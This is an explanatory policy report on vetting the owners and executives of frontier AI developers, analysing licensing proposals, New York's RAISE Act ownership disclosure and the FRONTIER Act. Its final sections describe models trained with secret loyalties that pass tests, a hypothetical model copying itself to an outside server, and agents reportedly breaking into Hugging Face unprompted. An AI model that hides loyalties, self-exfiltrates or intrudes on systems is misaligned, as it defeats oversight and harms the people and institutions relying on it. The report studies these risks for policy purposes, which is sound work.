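# Suitability tests for the owners and leaders of licensed frontier AI developers

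## What is a frontier AI license, and what would a suitability test add?

A frontier AI license is government permission to build or release an AI model at or near the highest capability then available. Training such a model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, do it. Supporters of licensing argue that these models could help people make biological weapons or break into computer systems, or could escape their developers' control, and that a government should check for such dangers beforehand instead of punishing the developer afterwards. Under most proposals, the government would examine the model and the company's safety procedures. With a suitability test, the licensing authority would also assess whether a named owner or executive has the honesty, integrity and record that the license requires.

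*Certified Safe* (2024), a report on how approval rules for frontier AI might work, records that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, both spoke in favor of licensing before the US Senate in 2023. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that would tie licenses to risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. More recently, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

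The United States has no general licensing law for frontier AI. A 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary framework for early government access to new models and disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. Bills in Congress that would require audits and evaluations have not become law, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam noted in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026), though several states have passed narrower rules. In practice, the federal government may have gone further than the statutes. In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and forced them out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, described this as "de facto licensing".

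### One model's path from training to release

Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes three stages in developing a frontier model: acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. A government can impose requirements at each stage, and on different companies. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) sorts policies by the actor they target, from chip makers to the businesses that deploy applications; licensing proposals mainly target cloud providers and model developers.

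The lightest duty is registration. A developer tells an authority who it is and what it plans to train, and the authority records this but cannot refuse. Registration can also be the first step of a licensing system. In Smith's account, a developer registers with a government body, which then requires it to follow certain practices during training and deployment.

Company A has no data center, so it rents thousands of specialized chips from a cloud provider. A license for large computing clusters would apply to the provider's facility. Smith's example is Microsoft, which would need a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models. Security is the main concern at this stage, because a thief can steal the finished model from a badly protected cluster. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using hardware to regulate the developer as well,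 by allowing only companies that accept oversight to accumulate the chips that a frontier training run needs. Both schemes assume that the authority can find the clusters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that newer training methods could let a developer spread a frontier-scale run over scattered hardware and avoid the registration and monitoring of large sites.

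Before training starts, Company A may also need a developer license, which is permission to train or operate frontier models at all. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, suggested conditions such as protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. It reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, and a summary under the same title by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether licensing was warranted yet.

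Some months later, Company A's model is ready. A model license is permission to release or use that one model, and Company A would obtain it with evidence from tests. These include red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Model licensing is usually compared to drug approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes between releasing a model by publishing its weights and releasing it through an API. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone can copy them once they are published. An API is a connection that lets customers use the model while the developer keeps the weights. An authority could require approval for either kind of release.

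A model license on its own comes late in a model's development. A 2026 article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, proposes a power to pause releases that would involve the regulator only when a developer wants to make a model broadly available. This has the advantage of keeping officials out of training, testing and refinement, but Company A's staff may have been using the model for months by then. The policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that insiders can misuse an unreleased model and adversaries can obtain it. She would have someone regularly assess the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds the case of a developer that never intends a broad release and sells only what the model produces.

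Lawmakers need not adopt all of these permissions or keep them separate. Smith observes that a single license could cover every stage, with duties that continue through training and deployment, or that a deployment license could carry conditions on how the developer trained the model.

### Product, organization and people

Whatever form the license takes, the authority that grants it can ask whether the product is safe, whether the organization is competent and whether the people in control deserve trust. Each question needs different evidence. The authority or an independent laboratory tests the model to judge the product. Auditors judge the organization by finding out who at Company A can reach the weights, how the company handles incidents and whether its safety staff have the standing to stop a training run. The authority has to judge the people in control by their past conduct as individuals.

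A suitability test assesses only whether the people in control of a developer are trustworthy. Company A's model might pass every test and its security team might be excellent, even though its founder has twice deceived regulators in another industry. The test results would be accurate, but regulators couldn't tell from them what the founder will order next year. Scrupulous owners can also run a careless laboratory, so a suitability test wouldn't establish that the developer's work is safe. Bank and insurance supervisors already use suitability tests, often under the name "fit-and-proper test".

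Licensing proposals for frontier AI have mostly dealt with products and organizations. Smith lists information security, model evaluation and monitoring after deployment, but not the owners' character. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework sets the same type of conditions. In an essay of November 30, 2026, which UA.News summarized in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei proposed risk assessments before each training run, mandatory tests backed by a power to ban a release, and independent assessors with the access of an employee. The assessors would come closest to watching people at work, but their task is to verify that the company follows its security rules.

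Some of the examples in *Frontier AI Regulation* are precedents for judging individuals. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, combines registration and inspections with security risk assessments meant to keep bad actors away from the material. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors or officers of public companies as a penalty for past misconduct. A suitability test would instead judge people when they seek control of a developer. The authority would have less evidence at that point and might refuse someone who would never have done any harm.

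### Regulating the company instead of the model

A test of owners presupposes rules that apply to a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) made a detailed case for such rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their case begins with the legal trigger, the fact that brings a developer under a statute. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, used a property of the model as its trigger. The model had to be trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a later amendment added a computing cost of at least $100 million. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to new training methods and to extra computation spent on each answer. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

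Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to produce artificial training data or spent on a failed run that had to restart, and how to count operations if a model keeps learning after release. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold. A trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities would create a worse incentive, because a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for them.

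Developers train existing models further, combine them and surround them with other software, so a statute that requires a disclosure for every new model also has to specify which of these changes create one. A rule addressed to Company A can avoid this problem by requiring the company to report, at regular intervals, any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in whatever it is training, storing or deploying.

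Some risks also arise from the company rather than the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of a foreign adversary stealing a valuable algorithm, an employee whom the company failed to vet sabotaging its safety systems, and a developer secretly abolishing an internal safeguard. They compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory. US law therefore regulates much of finance by company and drugs by product.

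Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A developer might divide the spending among several companies to stay below that figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat such companies as one, such as the tests of common control in banking regulation, and that evasion would be easy to notice in such a small industry. They admit they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers far below the threshold. They also consider hybrid rules, under which training a single large model would bring the whole company under regulation. California's SB 53 works in roughly this way, according to Rahman.

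The case against relying on training computation alone is strong, because it rests on an actual model, o1-mini. It helps much less in deciding what the authority should demand of a company once the rules apply, and Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on that. The possibilities they list range from disclosure to supervision on the nuclear model, which includes security clearances for personnel, but they do not discuss suitability tests for owners. A reader can accept their trigger for regulation and still reject any vetting of a company's owners and leaders.

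If a government does want to vet owners and leaders, a developer license suits that purpose better than a model license. A model license is a decision about one model at one time, but Company A's founder has authority over every model the company trains, including those it never releases. A regulator that vetted people only through model licenses would examine the same founder at each release and would have no occasion to examine a buyer who took over between releases. If the founder proves dishonest but the latest model has passed its tests, refusing the model license keeps a useful product off the market and leaves the founder in charge, whereas a condition on the developer license can address the founder's role directly. A statute could still require every applicant for a model license to be of good standing, but it would then in effect be licensing developers.

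### Who controls Company A?

Vetting the people who control a company requires knowing who they are, and shareholdings can be misleading. Suppose Company A has 1,000 million shares. The founder holds 100 million with ten votes each, and other investors hold the remaining 900 million with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the shares but has about 53% of the votes.

| Holder | Shares (millions) | Votes per share | Votes (millions) | Share of equity | Share of votes |
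|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 52.6% |
| Other investors | 900 | 1 | 900 | 90% | 47.4% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,900 | 100% | 100% |

The founder holds supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares and which founders often keep when they sell most of the company to outsiders. With 52.6% of the votes, the founder wins any decision that a simple majority settles, which normally includes the election of directors. The founder is therefore a controlling owner, meaning a person or body that can decide how the company operates, whether through votes, a contract or a power to appoint directors. An investor who bought all 900 million ordinary shares would own nine-tenths of Company A, but the founder could still outvote them on every simple-majority decision. A suitability test that applied only to holders of more than a quarter of the equity would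 cover that investor but not the founder.

Control does not require shares. If Company A's charter let a charitable foundation with no shares appoint most of the directors, the foundation would be a controlling owner, and the founder's majority would carry much less control.

A beneficial owner is the person who benefits from or directs a shareholding, even if the company's register lists someone else as the holder. Suppose the register lists a bank as the holder of 200 million ordinary shares, but an investor abroad receives the dividends and tells the bank how to vote. That investor is the beneficial owner of 20% of the equity and directs 10.5% of the votes, enough for influence but well short of control. The founder could similarly register the 100 million supervoting shares in the name of a trust company. The register would then show a trustee with 52.6% of the votes, and the authority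 would have to find out whose instructions the trustee follows.

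## Do current laws and bills vet the people who own and run AI developers?

A New York law will soon require the largest frontier developers to name their main owners, and a bill in Congress would require the same nationwide. Neither includes a suitability test. If a filing showed that a buyer with a fraud conviction had taken over a developer, neither would let officials undo the purchase. Most other laws and proposals cover model testing and companies' safety procedures.

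### The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

Three years ago a licensing agency was a mainstream idea in Washington. Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent oversight body to run the licensing, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested conditions that a license might carry. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill under which a new federal agency would issue permits for the most dangerous systems. Later that year ControlAI, a British campaign group, proposed three tiers of license in *A Narrow Path*: one for running a large computing cluster, one for training a powerful model and one for putting an approved model to a significantly new use. Any of these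 agencies could have added questions about owners to its application.

None of the plans became law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government came to oppose state regulation of frontier AI, while a consensus formed around a lighter duty for developers to write and publish a safety framework, which explains how they measure and limit the risks of their models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counted three states with such statutes in August 2026, when the administration was also holding back releases on criteria it had not specified.

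### Proposals from Congress and the developers

Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with S. 2938, which would require government testing before release (discussed in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The U.S. Senate text would also have officials prepare options for dealing with artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". Nationalization would replace a developer's owners even if no one had found fault with them.

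In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, called for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company to evaluate and report risks. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him repeating the demand for "protocols and monitors" in October. Press reports in December described his MONITOR Act as requiring approval before release, which would make it a model license. Monitors working inside Company A would see more of its executives than an outside laboratory does, and might notice a chief executive overruling the safety staff, for example. But Schiff's September proposal has them report on risks, not on whether executives are suitable, and a model license would not cover a change of owner between releases.

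On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more openness from developers. It would also add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors were still collecting comments on the legislative text, so a rule on owners could still be added.

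The developers have written proposals too. OpenAI's plan of June 2026 would require a government evaluation before each release, carried out by CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic has its own draft bill, and Amodei's November essay went further than OpenAI's plan by including a power to ban a release. Under both companies' proposals, the government would focus on the model and its security.

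Several other bills would control what AI systems do. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists a bill requiring developers to keep a means of shutting their systems down, and a planned ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Under another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, federal guidelines would tell organizations how to track AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without supervision, and how to verify who built them. This limited identity check would not show who controls the company that built an agent.

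### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. They reportedly had until the end of the year to hire the auditors. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

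The accord has a weakness as a check on owners that better wording would not fix. The company hires the auditor, so the people a suitability test would examine choose their examiner and can decline to renew the contract. The auditor may still do honest work on security controls, where it can inspect logs and repeat procedures. Telling a client that its chief executive is untrustworthy would be much harder, and under a voluntary agreement nobody would have to act on that finding.

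### California, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 resemble New York's law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names all three as state frontier-safety statutes whose subjects the federal bill would take over: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. An authority can enforce rules on all of these without knowing anything about an owner's past. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. Such a report could expose a dishonest executive, but only after the executive had taken charge.

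The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the "provider", meaning the person or company that develops a model and puts it on the market. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations. It must then test the model, keep it secure and report serious incidents. A provider outside the Union must also appoint a representative inside it, who keeps technical documents ready for officials and must resign if the provider breaks the Act. The representative is the company's agent and need not own or manage any part of it. If the company's founder sold their stake, the company would remain the provider and its representative could stay in place.

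### New York's section 1428, clause by clause

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the most developed rule on ownership. The rule applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the law. The department's staff know how to vet buyers because they already decide who may take control of New York's banks and insurers, but the RAISE Act gives them a different job.

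The first subdivision of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. This is only a registration requirement, which Company A meets by filing and paying, though it resembles a licensing condition in that the company may not do this work without the statement.

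Subdivision 2 lets the office prescribe the statement's form and contents, so the office might ask for more than the statute lists, such as voting rights or the names of executives. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of a frontier model passes to someone else or the reported information changes materially.

Subdivision 3 sets out what the filing must contain. Company A must give its names and addresses, along with three contacts for officials. If Company A or its ultimate parent is private, it must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. The look-back makes it harder for an owner to avoid being listed by selling shares shortly before a filing. If Company A or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must list only those who beneficially own 50% or more, with no look-back. The filing need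 not name the chief executive unless Company A chooses the chief executive as a contact.

Subdivision 4 divides the office's costs among the developers, and subdivision 5 sets the penalties. Subdivision 6 requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details. It does not clearly require the office to publish the owners' names, so the public may learn that a developer has filed without learning who owns it.

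### A penalty of $365,000 a year

A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. Over a year this comes to 365 × $1,000 = $365,000. The smallest company under the law has revenue of just over $500 million, so the penalty would take

$365,000 / $500,000,000 = 0.073%

of its annual revenue, or about what it earns in six and a half hours. An owner with a strong reason to stay hidden could treat that as a modest fee. The developer would also owe any unpaid assessment.

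The daily penalty may not be the only one, because section 1428 adds it to any other penalty under the RAISE Act. Under section 1427, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. A court could decide that a disclosure statement is such a document. In that case, a first violation lasting a year would cost up to $1.365 million, still less than 0.3% of revenue at the threshold. A court order would be a greater threat to Company A. New York's attorney general has a general power to ask a court to stop persistent illegality in business, and could use it to enforce the ban on operating without a statement.

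The revenue threshold also leaves a gap. A laboratory that raised several billion dollars from investors but had no revenue could train models as powerful as Company A's while its owners stayed off the list. A laboratory under common control with a large business could not avoid the threshold this way, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates.

### Company A's founder after a flotation

While Company A is private, the statement would list both the founder, who owns 10% of the shares, and the investor abroad, who holds 20% through a bank. Both stakes exceed the 5% threshold, and the investor's counts because the rule covers beneficial owners.

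Suppose the outside investors then sell their ordinary shares on a stock exchange. The founder keeps the supervoting shares, which carry 52.6% of the votes. But Company A is now publicly traded, so the threshold rises to a 50% interest. If an interest means a share of the equity, which is the more natural reading, the company no longer has to name the founder. The five-year look-back doesn't change this, because it applies only to private companies. Nobody else owns half of Company A, so the company could comply by reporting that it has no owner to name.

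If an interest meant voting power, the founder's 52.6% would meet the threshold, but only just. The RAISE Act defines neither "interest" nor "beneficially own", though the office could settle the question by regulation. Companies often issue new shares when they go public. If this company issued 100 million new ordinary shares, the founder would hold 1,000 million of 2,000 million votes, exactly 50%, and 9.1% of the equity. Issuing one more share would take the founder below the threshold. A founder with slightly under half the votes still wins nearly every shareholder vote, because many small investors never vote.

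| Company A | Founder's equity | Founder's votes | On the list if "interest" means equity? | On the list if it means votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 10% | 52.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Listed, no new shares | 10% | 52.6% | No | Yes |
| Listed, 100 million new shares | 9.1% | 50.0% | No | Yes, exactly at the threshold |
| Listed, 150 million new shares | 8.7% | 48.8% | No | No |

The gentler treatment of listed companies has a reasonable explanation. Federal securities law already makes holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares identify themselves, and it counts a person who directs the votes as a beneficial owner. New York's officials could find the founder in those filings, but they would have to look for the name themselves, and a change in the federal filings would not require Company A to renew its statement in New York.

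The same threshold produces odd results when shares are sold. A buyer of all the listed company's ordinary shares must be named on a renewed statement, despite having no control. If someone instead buys the founder's 100 million supervoting shares, and the charter lets those shares keep their extra votes after the sale, that person controls Company A with 10% of the equity. If the threshold is read as measuring equity, the office does not receive this buyer's name. Neither purchase activates the separate trigger for a transfer of the model, because Company A still owns the model.

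### Why this is disclosure and not vetting

If Company A, which is private, files an accurate statement on time that names the founder who has twice deceived regulators in another industry, it has complied in full. This would be true even if the office used its power over the form to ask about past sanctions and Company A truthfully listed both. Section 1428 gives the office no standard of honesty or integrity to apply, and no power to reject a complete statement because of who it names. Its penalties are for missing statements, false information and unpaid assessments, so the dishonest founder would owe no penalty, while a scrupulous founder whose lawyers filed 30 days late would risk $30,000.

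The office also learns of new owners later than it would under a prior-approval rule. When somebody buys a majority of private Company A, the list of owners changes and the company must renew its statement. But the section sets no waiting period before the purchase and gives the office no right to object, so the buyer may have replaced the board by the time an official reads the new name.

New York's RAISE Act prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Both rules exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. The civil penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These rules have an advantage over a test of character because the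 authority only has to prove what the company said and that it was false or misleading. But the company pays the penalty, and the executive who ordered the false statement can remain in charge.

A list of owners would still be useful to an authority that later received the power to vet them. A record of former owners going back five years would help it trace a sale to a relative or a friendly trust. For that purpose, the 50% threshold is the part of section 1428 that most needs changing, because a list based on equity can leave out a founder whose control comes from supervoting shares.

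### The FRONTIER Act would license the auditors

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was among the original cosponsors and proposed revisions in November. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

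Large developers would have to register with a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomed this as the first federal registry of frontier developers, from which the Commerce Department would at least learn who owns them. The ownership clause copies New York's thresholds, including the 50% rule for listed companies, so Company A's founder could be left off the federal list too. Developers would have to renew their registration every year, and no later than the date when a model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. This is stricter than New York's wording but still leaves the government no decision to make.

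The specific penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The enforcement clause matters more, because it would also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction to make a developer comply. Since the bill forbids a large developer to work on a frontier model without a current statement, a judge could in principle stop Company A's training until it named its owners. The injunction would have served its purpose once Company A filed the names, whoever the owners were.

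The bill's licenses are for independent verification organizations, the auditors that very large developers would have to hire. The under secretary could license an auditor only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its plan for assessing developers was adequate. The regulations would have to cover the auditor's funding and conflicts of interest, and provide for self-audits to check the independence of its personnel and leadership. If a material change later compromised the auditor's independence, the under secretary would have to revoke the license.

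The FRONTIER Act provides for a limited inquiry into the leaders of an auditing firm, and for the loss of the firm's license after a harmful change, but it has no equivalent provisions for developers. The inquiry covers conflicts of interest, which are easier to check than character. It makes sense to start with auditors because the government would rely on their reports. But an independent auditor can only recommend changes to the developer, whose owners can carry them out or ignore them.

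The auditors might nevertheless collect evidence about individuals. They would assess a very large developer's governance at least every six months, with access to its records and personnel. A separate annual audit, which also covers large developers, must examine whether the company has given enough authority to the senior staff responsible for its safety framework. If Company A's founder had stripped those staff of their authority, either review could reveal it. The under secretary would then have a written account of the founder's conduct, but no power to remove the founder from the company.

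One provision comes closer to a rule on persons. It would let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The restriction could apply to development or internal use "by or with respect to particular persons". If there were evidence that Company A's founder was about to use an unreleased model for a cyberattack, an order could apparently bar the founder from using it. The order would also bind Company A's successors, so selling the company would not end it. A willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

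Such an emergency order is a poor substitute for a suitability test because it is suited to stopping a specific act, while letting someone control a developer has effects for years. The secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk arising from the development or use of a particular model, and a record of fraud in another industry would not establish one. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a new finding. The founder would keep the shares and the votes while the order was in force.

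### The texts compared

Summaries are unreliable on ownership rules. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act from Trahan's office mentions that large developers must register but omits the list of owners. A dash in the table means that a summary or news report does not cover the point, though the full text may. Where an entry is based on the full text, "no test" and "no approval" mean that the text contains none.

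| Law or proposal | What needs a license, registration or approval | Owners and executives | Change of ownership | Basis of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York section 1428 | Large developers register | Names of owners above 5% (private) or 50% (listed), counting the threshold itself; no test | New statement; no approval | Full text |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Large developers register; auditors need a license | Same thresholds as New York; no test | New statement by the date of the change; no approval | Full text |
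| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports; no license mentioned | — | — | Sponsors' announcement |
| MONITOR Act | Models need approval before release | — | — | Press reports |
| OpenAI's plan, June 2026 | Government evaluates models but cannot block them | — | — | Think tank's analysis |
| California SB 53, Illinois SB 315 | Rules on transparency, auditing or incidents | — | — | Congressional summary |
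| EU AI Act | Providers notify the Commission of the most powerful models | Foreign providers appoint a representative | — | Summary of the duties on models |
| White House accord | Nothing; companies make voluntary promises | Board committee and outside auditor | — | News reports |

### Could a state add a suitability test?

New York could amend section 1428 to give its financial regulator a say over owners, but the federal FRONTIER Act might prevent this. The act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. One of these areas is outside assessment of a developer's compliance with rules on catastrophic risk, including any requirement to obtain registration or "other approval" before developing a model. A state suitability test would require such an approval, and its supporters would justify it by citing catastrophic risk. Company A's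 lawyers would therefore have a strong argument that the federal law displaced the state test.

It is less certain whether New York's existing list would survive. It may, because a list of owners discloses nothing about a company's risk procedures. But developers must meet this requirement before they may work, and the bill's sponsors aimed the clause at the RAISE Act, among other laws. If section 1428 fell, the federal registry would supply much the same information from developers that met its spending threshold, but New York could no longer build a suitability test on its own list.

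Other federal proposals differ in how much they would let states regulate. The earlier draft that contained these safety rules, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's rules as a minimum to which states could add stronger protections. A state test of owners could be one such protection.

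Congress had not chosen between these approaches by the end of November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing that month and a possible floor vote in December. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects frontier safety to be a priority for the new majorities, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and could redraft the ownership clause first.

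## What harm would vetting owners and executives prevent?

The owner of a frontier developer could use a safe, well-guarded model to hurt people or take power, or could lie to the officials who enforce the other rules. These are deliberate acts by someone in charge. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, without any person telling them to, so it is harder to argue that vetting would have prevented that incident.

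### Malevolent people with advanced AI

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, make the broadest argument. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering on a vast scale, funded Althaus's work on it. They focus on four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality.
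- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, without empathy or guilt.
- Sadism: pleasure in other people's pain.

Most people have some of these traits to a small degree. Althaus and Baumann call a person malevolent only if at least some of the traits are highly elevated, as in someone who would kill former friends to consolidate power.

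There are two reasons to expect Machiavellian and narcissistic people near the top of large organizations. First, they often crave power and fame, and ruthlessness can help them win both, especially where rivals hesitate to betray anyone. Second, their traits may serve an employer, since a callous and self-assured executive can be good at negotiating, motivating staff or charming the public. A company therefore has little reason to screen out such people itself, particularly if outsiders would suffer most of the harm, which is a fair argument for giving the job to an outside authority.

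Vetting matters more with advanced AI because the technology could remove the limits on what one person can do. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with a human-level AI that reliably did what he wanted, and a way to avoid death by copying his mind onto a computer. Nobody would be left to restrain him, and his rule could last indefinitely. Because the danger in this scenario comes from the person instructing the AI, a model license would offer little protection if its tests checked only whether the model followed instructions.

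Althaus and Baumann also describe less extreme ways malevolent people could cause disaster. Such people tend to take more risks, so one who led an AI project might ignore warning signs and skip precautions. They are also more willing to make threats, which could turn a dispute between rival AI projects into a dangerous conflict.

The historical evidence for this comes mainly from dictators. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered more than personality. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider risks, such as war and corruption, "fairly weak". The inference from dictators to executives is weaker still, because a chief executive has no army or secret police. Power can also corrupt people after they obtain it, and a test at appointment would miss them.

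Later work has not settled these doubts. Several posts listed in EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* deal with how to define and measure the traits. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours rates the problem "sometimes recommended" in its own *Risks from malevolent actors* and knows of fewer good opportunities to work on it than on its top priorities.

### Taking power with a company's own AI

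*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how an executive without an army might seize a state. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the government running, and any of these people could refuse or raise the alarm. AI systems that could do their work would make their cooperation unnecessary.

An owner or executive could give a model a secret loyalty. Suppose Company A's founder has a small team train a model to serve the founder while behaving normally in tests. The army and several ministries buy the model because it passes their checks. The company also uses the model to help develop later ones, which inherit the loyalty. Once enough weapons and computer networks depend on these models, the founder can turn the models against the government.

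Exclusive access is simpler because nobody has to tamper with the model. The founder keeps Company A's best model inside the company and runs many copies of it to plan strategy, find security flaws, design weapons and write propaganda. Officials and rival companies have only weaker models, so they may not notice the plan or be able to resist it.

Whether vetting would stop either plot depends on the plotter. Vetting could keep out a buyer with a record of bribing officials or abusing an earlier position. But a coup doesn't require sadism or psychopathy. A founder with no record of misconduct might attempt one out of a sincere belief that a rival would misuse the technology and that only they could be trusted with it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly recommend measures that work whatever the plotter's character, such as auditing models for secret loyalties, restricting how insiders use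 them and sharing access to the best models among several parties.

Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI being able to replace soldiers and officials on a large scale. But it explains how a company's leader could acquire a dictator's power, which the argument from malevolence does not.

### Rules that depend on honest reports

The third argument concerns honest reporting and applies even without a catastrophe. Officials learn much of what happens inside a developer from the developer itself, so incident-reporting rules work only if someone reports the incident. If Company A's unreleased model tried to copy itself to an outside server, the founder could tell staff to record the event as a software fault, and the authority would have no reason to investigate.

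Penalties for false statements help only if the authority is likely to discover them. If the founder thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected penalty for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act is at most

0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000,

which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in under two hours. Delaying a major release could cost far more. A suitability test could help here by keeping out people who have already shown that they will lie to a regulator when it pays.

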